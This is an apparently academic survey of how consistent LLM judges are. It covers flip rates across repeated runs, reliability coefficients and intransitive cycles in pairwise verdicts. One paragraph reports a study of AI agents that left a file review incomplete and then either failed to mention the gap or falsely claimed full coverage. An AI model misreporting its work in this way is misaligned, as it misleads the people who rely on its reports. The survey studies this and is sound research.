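Schroeder and Wood-Doughty asked three small open-weight judges to pick the best of five answers, labelled A to E, and repeated each question 100 times. At temperatures from 0.25 to 1, omega ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, and the researchers considered many of these values questionable or worse. But by the formula above, an omega of 0.6 over 100 equally good runs would mean a single-run reliability of about 0.015, or almost no agreement between runs, which is hard to believe at a temperature of 0.25. Part of the problem may be that omega is designed for numbers, and the letters A to E have no natural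 order. The sample was also small. The researchers drew one question from each category, which gave them only eight from MT-Bench, a widely used set of chat questions. One judge's omega on MT-Bench was 0.46, 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 as the temperature fell from 1 to 0.25, which looks more like estimation error than an effect of temperature.

### How the choice of items changes the coefficient

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows how easy it is to mistake a property of the items for a property of the judge. Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions, each from a checklist of ten claims, and so knew which claims each one contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 then marked which of the ten claims were in each answer. It gave usable output for 180 answers and got 4.7% of the marks wrong.

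Zhu then calculated KR-20, a coefficient for tests made up of yes-or-no questions:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ_j p_j(1 − p_j) / s²)

K is the number of claims on the checklist, p_j is the share of answers marked as containing claim j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. KR-20 can be computed from a single run. It shows whether the claims on a checklist tend to rank the answers the same way, so it does not measure whether the judge agrees with itself across repeated runs.

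KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's marks and 0.523 for the correct marks. Since a perfect marker would have received almost the same figure as the judge, 0.52 is not evidence that the judge's reliability is mediocre.

KR-20 was low mainly because of how Zhu built the answers. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, Zhu changed only how much the answers differed in the number of claims they contained. KR-20 rose from 0.01 for the most uniform set to 0.68 for the most varied. A judge that was wrong 20% of the time on a varied set scored 0.457, slightly above the 0.451 for a judge wrong 10% of the time on a less varied set.

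The close match between 0.522 and 0.523 was partly luck. If the judge had made the same number of mistakes independently of one another, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470. Its mistakes instead clustered in certain questions and answers, and the formula does not distinguish such clusters from real differences in quality. Systematic errors can therefore raise a reliability coefficient.

Alpha and the ICC do use repeated runs, but they also depend on the items, because both compare the judge's inconsistency with the variety in its verdicts. A fixed pass mark for these coefficients is therefore hard to defend. Zhu criticises *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* on these grounds for ruling out models as judges when their reliability falls below 0.7.

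Zhu recommends reporting how varied the items are alongside any coefficient, and calculating the same coefficient for the correct labels. The second step is impossible for a criterion such as moral acceptability, which has no agreed labels. The flip rate is not divided by a measure of item variety, but it still depends on the items because a judge flips more often on close pairs. No single number describes a judge independently of the items, so a fair comparison of two judges must use the same items for both.

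Even when two judges score the same items, a difference in their coefficients can have more than one cause. In Yagubyan's test, GPT-4.1-mini had a much higher ICC than GPT-4o-mini, although their average minority shares in pairwise judging were almost equal. Its scores may have been steadier, or they may have covered more of the scale. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was nearly twice GPT-4o-mini's (0.36 points against 0.19), which gives some support to the wider spread as the explanation.

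### What repeated runs have found

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open-weight judges three times each with sampling switched on. For each of 761 pairs of MT-Bench conversations, the judges chose one assistant or called a tie. Alpha was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.507 for a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and 0.563 for Qwen3-32B. All three are far below 0.8, a common threshold for good agreement.

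Qwen3-32B, the most consistent of the judges, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the pairs. When the verdicts split two to one, two of the three comparisons between runs show a disagreement, and when all three verdicts differ, every comparison does. Its flip rate, the share of comparisons between runs that show a disagreement, was therefore between 26% and 39%.

Each judge had a higher alpha when it had to say whether a summary was consistent with its source article, at 0.326, 0.628 and 0.788. Haldar and Hockenmaier found no significant change in self-agreement in early trials with up to ten runs. One would expect this of alpha because it averages over pairs, but a waver fraction would change with the number of runs.

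Yagubyan's questions came from ten categories, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o wrote the responses. At a temperature of 1, the two judges' minority shares averaged 13.3% and 13.9%, but the medians were only 4% and 6%. In the question-by-question results, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in all 50 runs on 11 of the 29 questions and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 14, though the paper's summary table lists 8 and 10. Each judge had eight questions with a minority share above 20%. The highest was 56%, on a reasoning question where the most common verdict was a tie. A minority share can exceed 50% only because the judge had three options.

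Yagubyan shuffled the order of the responses, so these figures include any order effect. The paper also defines "A" inconsistently, in one place as GPT-4o-mini's response and in another as whichever response came first. If "A" meant the first response, a judge that always preferred the same text would change letters whenever the order changed, and its minority share would be near 50%. The many shares of zero suggest that "A" refers to a fixed response. If so, 13.6% is an upper limit on the average minority share with the order held constant, and the paper's evidence of position bias, a majority for A on 72% of questions, shows only that GPT-4o-mini usually preferred its own responses.

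Ayyagari's test was much larger. Four judges compared answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer. The prompts came from two sets of user requests, 500 from Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2, which gave 5,000 and 8,050 comparisons. Each judge made every comparison ten times at temperature zero, always with the reference answer first.

| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Lead changes, MT-Bench |
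|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |

For the last column, each judge instead scored MT-Bench answers one at a time, and Ayyagari counted how often the higher-scoring of two models changed between runs, including changes to or from a tie. Sonnet 4.6 was more consistent than Sonnet 4.5 at choosing between answers but less consistent by this measure. Gemini's average score was 9.58 out of 10, so many of its comparisons may have been stable ties at the top of the scale. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 7.64, which left more room for scores to move.

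Most flips came from a minority of comparisons. Gemini's verdict changed at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons and 13.5% of those from AlpacaEval 2, and on these about 40% of run pairs disagreed. Among the Arena-Hard comparisons where Gemini's verdict changed, only 26% had a single run that differed from the rest, and half split seven to three or closer. These flips mostly cancelled out in Gemini's overall rankings, but they would matter to someone relying on a single verdict.

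Claude Haiku's verdict varied between runs on only about 19 of 5,000 comparisons, but its flip rate on those was 34%, not much lower than Gemini's. The four judges differed greatly in how often their verdicts varied, but very little in how evenly the verdicts split when they did. Ayyagari points out that the flip rate on such comparisons also depends on the number of runs. If every possible split were equally common, it would be 40.7% for ten runs (splits from 1–9 to 9–1) and 50% for five.

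### Why the figures differ

Converting the results to flip rates removes the differences in definition, but a large gap remains.

| Study | Judges | Temperature | Runs | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haldar and Hockenmaier, MT-Bench | Qwen3-32B | Sampling on | 3 | 26% to 39% |
| Yagubyan, order shuffled | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini | 1 | 50 | About 18% and 19% |
| Ayyagari, pairwise tests | Four commercial models | 0 | 10 | 0.13% to 9.7% |
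| Weng and colleagues, agent safety | Five commercial models | 0 | 3 | 0.7% to 6.8% |

Part of the gap comes from how close the responses were in quality. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality. Ayyagari compared newer models with answers from older versions of GPT-4, and many of those comparisons were probably one-sided. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty's results fit this pattern, although their omega values are doubtful. All three judges were less consistent on questions where nearly all five answers were correct than on harder questions where most were wrong. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty suggest that the judges had trouble telling good answers apart.

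Temperature explains another part of the inconsistency. Yagubyan's minority shares fell sharply at temperature zero, but by very different amounts for the two judges. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty ran their judges on their own two graphics processors and measured perfect consistency at temperature zero. Ayyagari's judges ran on a commercial cloud platform and still changed verdicts at that setting. These tests differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the servers, but the contrast is consistent with the numerical differences that arise when a provider batches requests.

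In the best-controlled comparison, which used the same Arena-Hard items and platform for both judges, Sonnet 4.5 flipped its verdict 40 times as often as Haiku 4.5. Caching could explain some of this difference, but Haiku was also the steadiest of the five judges that Weng and colleagues tested on different items. A larger model is not necessarily steadier. Haiku's flip rate in that test was 0.7%, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6-sol, the most capable of the five.

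The answer format probably matters too. When Schroeder and Wood-Doughty gave their judges the correct answer and asked only whether a response was "correct" or "incorrect", omega rose to about 0.99. The answer key, the smaller set of options, or both could have caused the rise.

A judge can agree with itself much more on one criterion than on another. Haldar and Hockenmaier asked their judges to score the same summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The DeepSeek and Qwen judges had high self-agreement on coherence and factual consistency but very low self-agreement on fluency. The low agreement on fluency may be another effect of uniform items. If nearly all the summaries were grammatical, their fluency would vary little, and alpha would be low even if the scores rarely changed by more than a point.

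### Safety, honesty and other contested criteria

Few researchers have published results from rerunning a judge on identical inputs when the criterion is contested. Most of the published results concern safety, and item-level results for toxicity, fairness or political bias are hard to find.

Weng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, from their judges of agent safety. With three identical runs at temperature zero, the flip rates were:

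- Claude Haiku 4.5: 0.7%
- Gemini 3 Flash: 1.1%
- DeepSeek-V3.2: 5.0%
- GPT-5.6-sol: 6.3%
- GPT-5.4-mini: 6.8%

These flip rates are similar to Ayyagari's for general helpfulness, so judging safety did not produce unusually high ones. However, the judges did not all see the same number of items. Weng and colleagues also filled half the sample from one of their two sources with ambiguous cases, on which strict and lenient human labels differed, although such cases make up only about a tenth of that source. This could have raised the flip rates. But GPT-5.4-mini was less consistent on the other source, which had shorter and more formulaic records, so ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation.

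*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for judgments of honesty. AI agents had left a review of some files incomplete, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each agent admitted the gap, failed to mention it, or falsely claimed to have covered everything. It judged 774 cases eight times each and gave the same verdict all eight times in 91.1% of them. The average minority share was 2.3%, which corresponds to a flip rate of 3% to 4%.

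In 43 of the 69 cases where the verdict changed between runs, it switched between failing to mention the gap and making a false claim. People might also disagree about whether a misleading silence is a lie. A count of how many agents lied would therefore rely on the least stable distinction in the data.

Some safety benchmarks report only that the average score barely changed between runs. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which tests models that handle images as well as text, scored identical outputs three times and found very small standard deviations for safety awareness and helpfulness in most models. This supports the benchmark's comparisons between models, but it is weak evidence that individual verdicts are stable. With 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts and a flip rate of 10%, the percentage of "yes" verdicts would have a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points between runs, because changes in opposite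 directions cancel out.

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, also reports item-level variation. GPT-4o-mini scored 200 items per task ten times each, at temperature zero with a fixed seed. The 95% intervals for the average scores were at most 0.021 wide on a 0-to-1 scale, while the scores for an individual item typically had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05. The test covered four measures, including factual correctness and faithfulness to a source, but not the benchmark's judge ratings of whether a model's writing supports constitutional values such as freedom and equality.

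Two of Yagubyan's questions were about ethics. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on either, while GPT-4.1-mini gave its less common verdict in 16% of runs on one and 38% on the other. Two questions are too few to show a pattern, and the judges were told to pick the better response overall, not the more morally acceptable one.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues covered more criteria, but they changed the inputs by translating them. Six judges assessed replies for safety, helpfulness, refusal, warnings, explanation and cultural sensitivity, in English and in five translations. Verdicts on cultural sensitivity were the least consistent. For replies to violent or criminal requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts on this criterion agreed across languages only 58.5% of the time, with an alpha of 0.17. The judges ran at their default temperatures, so some of the disagreement may have been ordinary run-to-run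 variation, which could be measured by rerunning the judges on the unchanged English versions.

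## Counting cycles in pairwise verdicts

A judge can have a flip rate of zero and still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Self-agreement is measured on one pair at a time, so it cannot reveal this contradiction. To count cycles, an evaluator needs verdicts on every pair among at least three responses to the same question.

### Circular triads

Suppose the evaluator adds two more responses, D and E, to the question about the father's car keys, and the judge compares all ten pairs. A beats B, D and E. B beats C, D and E. C beats A and D, D beats E, and E beats C. The win counts for A through E are 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1.

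Five responses form ten triads, or sets of three. A triad is consistent if one response beats both of the others, and cyclic (or circular) if each response wins once. Three triads are cyclic here: A, B and C; A, C and E; and C, D and E.

M. G. Kendall and B. Babington Smith, in *On the Method of Paired Comparisons* (1940), gave a formula that finds this number from the win counts alone:

d = n(n − 1)(2n − 1)/12 − ½ Σ w_i²

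where d is the number of cyclic triads, n is the number of responses and w_i is the number of wins for response i. In the example, the first term is 15 and the squared wins add up to 24, so d = 15 − 12 = 3.

The formula works because every consistent triad has exactly one response that beats both others. A response with w wins is the winner of w(w − 1)/2 such triads, one for each pair of responses it beats. In the example, the total is 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 consistent triads, so the other three are cyclic.

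Kendall and Babington Smith also defined a coefficient of consistence, which compares d with the largest number of cyclic triads possible:

ζ = 1 − d / d_max

where d_max is (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even. For five responses the maximum is 5, so the coefficient is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

A judge that flipped a coin for each verdict would make a quarter of triads cyclic on average, because two of the eight possible outcomes for three verdicts are cycles. That is 2.5 of the ten triads, so the judge in the example did slightly worse than a coin. This is hard to see from the coefficient, because zero means as many cycles as possible rather than the result of coin flips. Coin flips among five responses average 0.5, so a value of 0.4 is worse than that average, even though it sounds like moderate consistency. The average for coin flips also depends on the number of responses.

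| Responses | Triads | Most that can be cyclic | Average for coin flips | Coefficient for coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 35 | 14 | 8.75 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 56 | 20 | 14 | 0.30 |

Finding no cycles on one item with few responses is also weak evidence of consistency. If coin flips decided every pairwise verdict, a set of five responses would have no cycles 12% of the time, and a set of eight about once in 6,700 tries.

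The formula works only if every pair has exactly one winner. If some verdicts are ties or missing, the evaluator has to check the triads one by one. With several runs, the count also depends on whether the evaluator counts cycles within each run or first takes the majority verdict on each pair, since taking the majority will remove some cycles that came from chance.

### Counting ties as contradictions

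If the judge can call a tie, the three verdicts on a triad can come out in 27 ways. Thirteen of these fit a ranking that allows ties. Of the other 14, only two are full cycles. In six, one item beats a second and the second beats a third, but the first and third tie. In the remaining six, two pairs tie and the third has a winner.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, count all 14 patterns as non-transitive. Two of the patterns they print are consistent, apparently because of a typing error. Their "percentage of non-transitive cases" is the share of questions on which the verdicts on three fixed assistants' responses form one of these patterns. They use the judge's probability for each response instead of its printed verdict, average it over two calls in each order, and treat anything from 0.475 to 0.525 as a tie.

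In tests of four trios of assistants on AlpacaEval's 805 questions, the rate of intransitivity was 4.0% to 8.5% with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and 20.9% to 22.9% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Both models are now old. Most of these cases depended on the tie band. Without it, the rates fell to between 0.25% and 2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and between 0.25% and 2.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

GPT-3.5-Turbo mostly chose by position, so averaging its probabilities over both answer orders gave values near 0.5, and many of its comparisons became ties. Its full cycles were about as rare as GPT-4-Turbo's. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, then decided its verdicts. A judge that always picked the longer answer would never produce a cycle.

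Ties also raise the share of triads expected to violate transitivity by chance. If one verdict in ten is a tie and the rest are coin flips, 33% of triads violate it, compared with 25% when there are no ties. If a third of verdicts are ties, the share rises to 52%.

In *TrustJudge*, Wang and colleagues use the same 14 patterns but record a tie when the judge's verdict changes with the order of the responses. Their "non-transitivity ratio" is the share of sets of k responses that contain at least one inconsistent triad. A set of four contains four triads and a set of five contains ten, so the ratio rises with k even though the verdicts are no less consistent.

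| Judge | Sets of four | Sets of five |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.2% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 24.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.4% | 54.7% |

The test material affects these ratios at least as much as the choice of judge does. In a second test, on 120 questions, Wang and colleagues had judges compare responses separately for factuality, coherence and helpfulness. Llama 3.1 70B's ratio for sets of three averaged 18.3% over the three criteria. For sets of four it averaged 44.7%, six times its figure in the main test.

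### Measuring the size of the contradiction

Counting patterns treats a near miss like a flat contradiction. If a judge always prefers A to B and B to C, it makes no difference to the count whether it picks A over C 49% of the time or never. Xu and colleagues therefore add a second measure, "soft non-transitivity deviation". It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a single strength and derives win probabilities from differences in strength. Under this model the log-odds add up:

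L(A, C) = L(A, B) + L(B, C), where L = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose the judge prefers A to B with probability 0.7 and B to C with probability 0.7. The model then predicts that the judge prefers A to C with probability 0.84. If the actual probability is 0.6, there is no cycle, but the three probabilities are inconsistent with the model. The measure predicts each pair from the other two in this way and averages the Jensen–Shannon divergence between prediction and observation. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they match. The formula printed in the paper has a sign reversed, so it returns the probability that B beats A.

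GPT-4-Turbo's deviation was 0.11 to 0.14, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's was 0.26 to 0.27. The tie band does not affect the deviation, so these figures are better evidence than the percentages that the weaker judge was less coherent. The measure is also stricter than a test for cycles. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and A to C with probability 0.9 each time ranks the three consistently, but its deviation is positive because the model predicts 0.99 for A over C.

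SAGE, a set of tests by Feng and colleagues, measures how many verdicts would have to change for all of them to fit a ranking, with ties allowed. In the car keys example, reversing two verdicts (C over A, and E over C) gives the consistent order A, B, C, D, E. The number of changes can be much smaller than the number of cycles because each verdict belongs to several triads. If a judge ranks seven responses perfectly except that it picks the worst over the best, that one verdict creates five cycles, and reversing it removes them all.

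In SAGE, thirteen judges compared six answers to each of 650 questions. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, so it gave 30 verdicts per question. In the easy set, the answers came from six models of very different ability, and the average number of changes needed ranged from 1.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 4.4 for Claude 3 Haiku. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers, and the average ranged from 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 8.9 for Llama 3.1 8B.

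Most of these changes are due to order effects. If a judge picks whichever response comes first, its two verdicts on that pair contradict each other, and exactly one has to change whichever response is ranked higher. Feng and colleagues also report the share of pairs with such contradictions, and multiplying it by the 15 pairs gives the minimum possible score. For GPT-5-Chat on the hard set, this minimum is 6.5 and the actual score is 6.7. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the minimum is 3.75 and the actual score is 4.1. The small difference does not prove that the judges had few cycles, though, because a judge with many order effects has fewer preferences that hold in both orders and could form a cycle.

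Twenty graduate students judged 50 of the questions and scored 2.2 on the easy set and 6.5 on the hard set. Different students judged the two orders of each pair, so their scores include disagreement between people as well as any individual's inconsistency.

SAGE breaks down its results by category, and about a fifth of the categories concern contested matters, namely safety questions. On the easy set, 11 of the 13 judges needed more changes on safety questions than on average. On the hard set, 10 of the 13 needed fewer. These results do not clearly show that safety questions make judges less coherent. Because the category describes the questions, the results also do not show what happens when harm or moral acceptability is itself the criterion.

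### Rates per triad, per document and per response

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, show that the rate of cycles depends heavily on whether it is calculated per triad or per article. Four judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 articles and had to answer "A" or "B", with no ties and no explanation. Across the judges and four criteria, 0.8% to 4.1% of triads were cyclic, but 33% to 67% of articles had at least one cycle.

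Each article has 56 triads. If 1% of triads were cyclic, independently of one another, 43% of articles would have at least one cycle. With four summaries per article, only 4% would. For Llama 3.1 70B on coherence, ten of the 30 articles had a cycle, but none had more than two.

A low average can also hide an item with many cycles. On one article, 17 of Mistral Small's 56 triads (30.4%) were cyclic, which gives a coefficient of consistence of 0.15. Coin flips would produce 14 cyclic triads on average.

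Gupta and Kumar conclude that the criterion matters more than the judge. Their comparison of scores with human ratings supports this, but their cycle rates do not. The average cycle rate varies more across judges (from 1.6% for Llama to 3.5% for Mistral Small) than across criteria (from 2.1% for relevance to 2.9% for fluency).

In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the highest figure, 68% of responses with Qwen2.5-Max as judge. The judge compared seven responses to each question in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. They drew an arrow from the loser of each pair to the winner, or arrows both ways if the verdict changed with the order. They then looked for clusters in which the arrows lead from every response to every other, directly or through other responses. The 68% is the share of responses in clusters of at least three, excluding clusters where every pair ties. One inconsistent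 arrow can bring several responses into a cluster.

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested judges on long answers to questions, mostly from Reddit and Stack Exchange. They report violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges had to pick a winner, and each verdict was the majority of three runs at temperature zero.

Jahan and colleagues call a triad "not testable" when one response has already beaten both of the others, because the last verdict cannot create a cycle. If they left such triads out of the denominator, a coin-flip judge would have a cycle rate of 33%. If they also left out triads where one response has already lost to both of the others, the rate would be 50%. They do not say how many triads they tested, so the gap between 12.2% and 15.3% could be due to chance.

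| Study | The rate is a share of | Are ties possible? | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | Questions, for one trio of assistants | Yes | 4.0% to 8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo | Questions, for one trio of assistants | Yes | 20.9% to 22.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, main test | Sets of five responses | Yes | 15.2% to 54.7% |
| Feng and colleagues, easy set | Verdicts that must change | Yes | 3.6% to 14.8% |
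| Feng and colleagues, hard set | Verdicts that must change | Yes | 13.6% to 29.6% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Triads | No | 0.8% to 4.1% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Articles with at least one cycle | No | 33% to 67% |
| Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Max | Responses in an inconsistent cluster | Yes | 68% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Triads, perhaps only some of them | No | 4.7% to 15.3% |

### One judge, seven rates

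These figures do not support even a rough ranking of the judges. A hypothetical judge compares seven responses of steadily decreasing quality. It picks the better response unless the two are adjacent in quality, and then it picks whichever is shown first. Every measure below describes this judge.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Full cycles, with order-dependent verdicts treated as ties | 0% of triads |
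| Full cycles, with one forced verdict per pair in random order | 3.6% of triads, on average |
| At least one cycle, with the same forced verdicts | 67% of questions |
| Inconsistent triads, counting ties | 14% of triads |
| Sets of five with an inconsistent triad, counting ties | 86% of sets |
| Verdicts that must change, out of both orders | 14% of verdicts |
| Responses in an inconsistent cluster | 100% of responses |

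Of the 35 triads, only the five made up of three consecutive responses in the ranking can be inconsistent. In each of them, the first response ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the first beats the third, so 14% of triads are inconsistent. If the judge is forced to choose and picks at random between tied responses, each of these five triads has a one-in-four chance of becoming a cycle, because the lower-ranked response must win both tied comparisons. The cluster measure gives 100% because ties link each response to the next along the whole ranking.

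The two forced-choice results, 3.6% of triads and 67% of questions, are close to the upper end of what Gupta and Kumar found. Their judges may have behaved quite differently from this one, but a judge that confuses only neighbors could still produce cycles in two thirds of documents.

Averaging over questions removes most cycles. Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo compare 20 assistants with one another and calculated each one's average win rate against every other. None of the 1,140 trios formed a cycle. With a single call in a random order for each comparison, they found one: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. The cycle rate for individual questions is therefore a poor guide to whether the overall ranking contains a cycle.

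### Close responses and forced choices

Closely matched responses raise the count under every one of these measures. If the verdicts are independent draws, the chance of a cycle on three responses is

P(cycle) = pqr + (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − r)

where p is the probability that A beats B, q that B beats C, and r that C beats A. Suppose the probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the judge prefers A to B and B to C equally strongly. If it does so 90% of the time, 2% of triads will be cyclic. At 75% the figure is 11%, at 60% it is 22%, and at 50% it reaches the coin-flip rate of 25%.

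The published results mostly follow this pattern. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was 8.5% for the trio of assistants closest in ability and 4.0% for a trio far apart. In SAGE, every judge's verdicts needed more changes on the hard set than on the easy set. Feng and colleagues got almost the same score for one judge when another model wrote the answers, so the difference was not due to something peculiar to Gemini 2.5 Flash's writing. The exception was GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose rate barely changed from one trio to another, as one would expect of a judge that mostly chose by position.

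When a judge must pick a winner between two nearly equal responses, its choice is arbitrary, and several arbitrary choices can form a cycle. Allowing ties can avoid those cycles, but it creates new contradictions if the measure counts ties. For Qwen2.5-Max, the share of responses in inconsistent clusters rose from an average of 68% to 77% when Yu and colleagues allowed ties.

Xu and colleagues also report that allowing ties makes a judge less transitive, but their results depend on whether the tie band is applied. They had GPT-4-Turbo explain its reasoning before choosing between responses from the closest trio. Without the band, allowing ties raised the number of non-transitive questions from 47 to 92 out of 805. With the band, the number fell slightly, from 153 to 144. The band had probably already turned many conflicting verdicts into ties, so letting the judge declare ties made little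 difference.

To test whether allowing ties helps, an evaluator should therefore count full cycles separately from the less serious contradictions that involve a tie.

### Whether scores avoid cycles

If the judge scores each response once, the scores cannot form a cycle. If A gets 7, B gets 6 and C gets 5, then A must rank above C. This would be true even if the scores were random, so the absence of cycles is not evidence of a good judge.

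Turning scores into pairwise verdicts can bring cycles back in at least two ways, though Xu and colleagues leave this question open. If the judge scores the responses afresh for each comparison, A might beat B 7 to 6, B beat C 7 to 6, and C beat A 7 to 6. If the evaluator treats a one-point difference as a tie, scores of 8, 7 and 6 make A tie with B and B tie with C, while A beats C. Both problems disappear if the evaluator keeps one score per response and compares the scores exactly.

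However, scoring does not make the judge's pairwise preferences more coherent. If those preferences form a cycle, any set of scores must contradict at least one of them. An evaluator who collects only scores will not see the contradiction, because seeing it requires comparing the scores with the pairwise verdicts.

Wang and colleagues found that scores on a five-point scale disagreed with pairwise verdicts on 23% of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B, 28% for GPT-4o and 37% for Llama 3.2 3B. These figures include conflicts involving a tie as well as reversals. A 100-point scale lowered the rate by two to five percentage points for the four judges tested, which suggests that coarse scores explain some but not most of the conflict.

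In SAGE, scores and pairwise verdicts matched on 46% to 78% of pairs in the easy set, depending on the judge. In the hard set, no judge exceeded 42%. Some of the largest mismatches were on safety questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores matched its pairwise verdicts on 79% of the easy factual pairs but only 34% of the easy safety pairs. This may be because the judge gave several safe answers to a harmful request the same score but still picked a favorite when it saw two of them together. If so, the scores may better reflect the differences in safety that the judge could detect, and the extra preferences in the pairwise verdicts may reflect style.

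## Deciding whether cycles are noise, order effects or conflicting standards

Suppose a judge compares the three responses about the father's car keys many times. It picks A over B in 60% of runs, B over C in 60%, and A over C in 70%. On every pair it leans toward the same order: A, then B, then C. A single run will still contain a cycle 22% of the time:

(0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3) + (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.108 + 0.112 = 0.22

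Deciding each pair among three items by coin flip would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so a cycle in one run is almost no evidence that the judge lacks a consistent order. Repetition helps, but slowly. If the judge has a consistent order but gives noisy verdicts, taking the majority verdict on each pair can reduce the chance of a cycle to 10% with 11 runs and below 0.1% with 101.

The direction of the cycles also helps identify their cause. The first term above is the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the second is the chance of the reverse cycle. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these chances are equal because the log-odds around the cycle sum to zero. If 100 runs on one question contain 30 cycles and 27 of them go the same way, noise around a Bradley–Terry order is a poor explanation.

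Rerunning the judge at temperature zero does not test for noise, because that setting hides how close each verdict was and can make a cycle that arose by chance look permanent.

### Weak and strong transitivity

Because single verdicts vary, definitions of consistency for such a judge apply to probabilities. Let P(A,B) be the probability that the judge picks A over B. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that

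if P(A,B) ≥ 1/2 and P(B,C) ≥ 1/2, then P(A,C) ≥ 1/2.

Strong stochastic transitivity requires that, under the same condition,

P(A,C) ≥ the larger of P(A,B) and P(B,C).

The opening example satisfies both versions. If the judge picked A over C only 55% of the time, it would satisfy the weak version but not the strong one. At 45%, it would also violate the weak version, and the majority verdicts would form a cycle.

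Strong transitivity holds in any model that gives each response one underlying score and adds independent noise from the same distribution to every score before comparing them. A violation therefore rules out all such models, including Bradley–Terry. Weak transitivity matters more for ranking, because when it holds, at least one order agrees with the majority verdict on every pair.

### Several orders in one judge

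A judge could also have several consistent rankings and switch between them from call to call. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) calls this the mixture model of transitive preference. P(A,B) is then the total probability of the rankings that place A above B.

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that voters with consistent preferences can produce a cyclic majority, and a judge that switches between consistent rankings can do the same. Suppose the judge picks one of three rankings at random, with equal probability. When it prioritizes safety, it ranks the responses A, B, C, because hiding the keys stops the father driving at once. When it prioritizes honesty, it ranks them B, C, A. When it prioritizes what is easiest for a tired carer, it ranks them C, A, B, because calling a helpline is easier than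 keeping up a lie, which is easier than arranging a doctor's visit.

| Order drawn | A against B | B against C | C against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | A, two-thirds | B, two-thirds | C, two-thirds |

Pooling more runs only makes this cycle more certain. Whether single runs also contain cycles depends on how often the judge draws a ranking. If it drew one ranking and kept it for a whole run, no single run would contain a cycle, even though the pooled verdicts would. But an evaluator normally sends each comparison as a separate call, so the judge would draw a new ranking each time, and 33% of single runs would contain a cycle. Nearly nine in ten of those cycles would go in the same direction as the pooled one.

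In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) use two extreme judges to show why an evaluator needs to measure cycles within runs separately from changes between runs. One judge picks a random ranking for each run and answers every comparison from it, so it never produces a cycle but gives a different ranking every time. The other always produces the same cycles, and so the same final ranking. The researchers tested three language models on deciding which homeless households should get services and which emergency patients to treat first. Llama's verdicts contained the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings changed least between runs.

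They also found that the coefficient of consistence, which falls as cycles become more common, rose with the number of candidates in simulated Bradley–Terry data but levelled off in the real data. This difference does not show that something other than noise caused the real cycles. If the added candidates come from the same population as the first ones, a random triad is equally likely to be cyclic in a long list and a short one, whatever causes the cycles.

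The mixture model limits how strong a cycle can be. Any one order can satisfy at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so

P(A,B) + P(B,C) + P(C,A) ≤ 2

and the three probabilities cannot average more than two-thirds. If each were 90%, they would add up to 2.7, and no mixture of orders could produce them.

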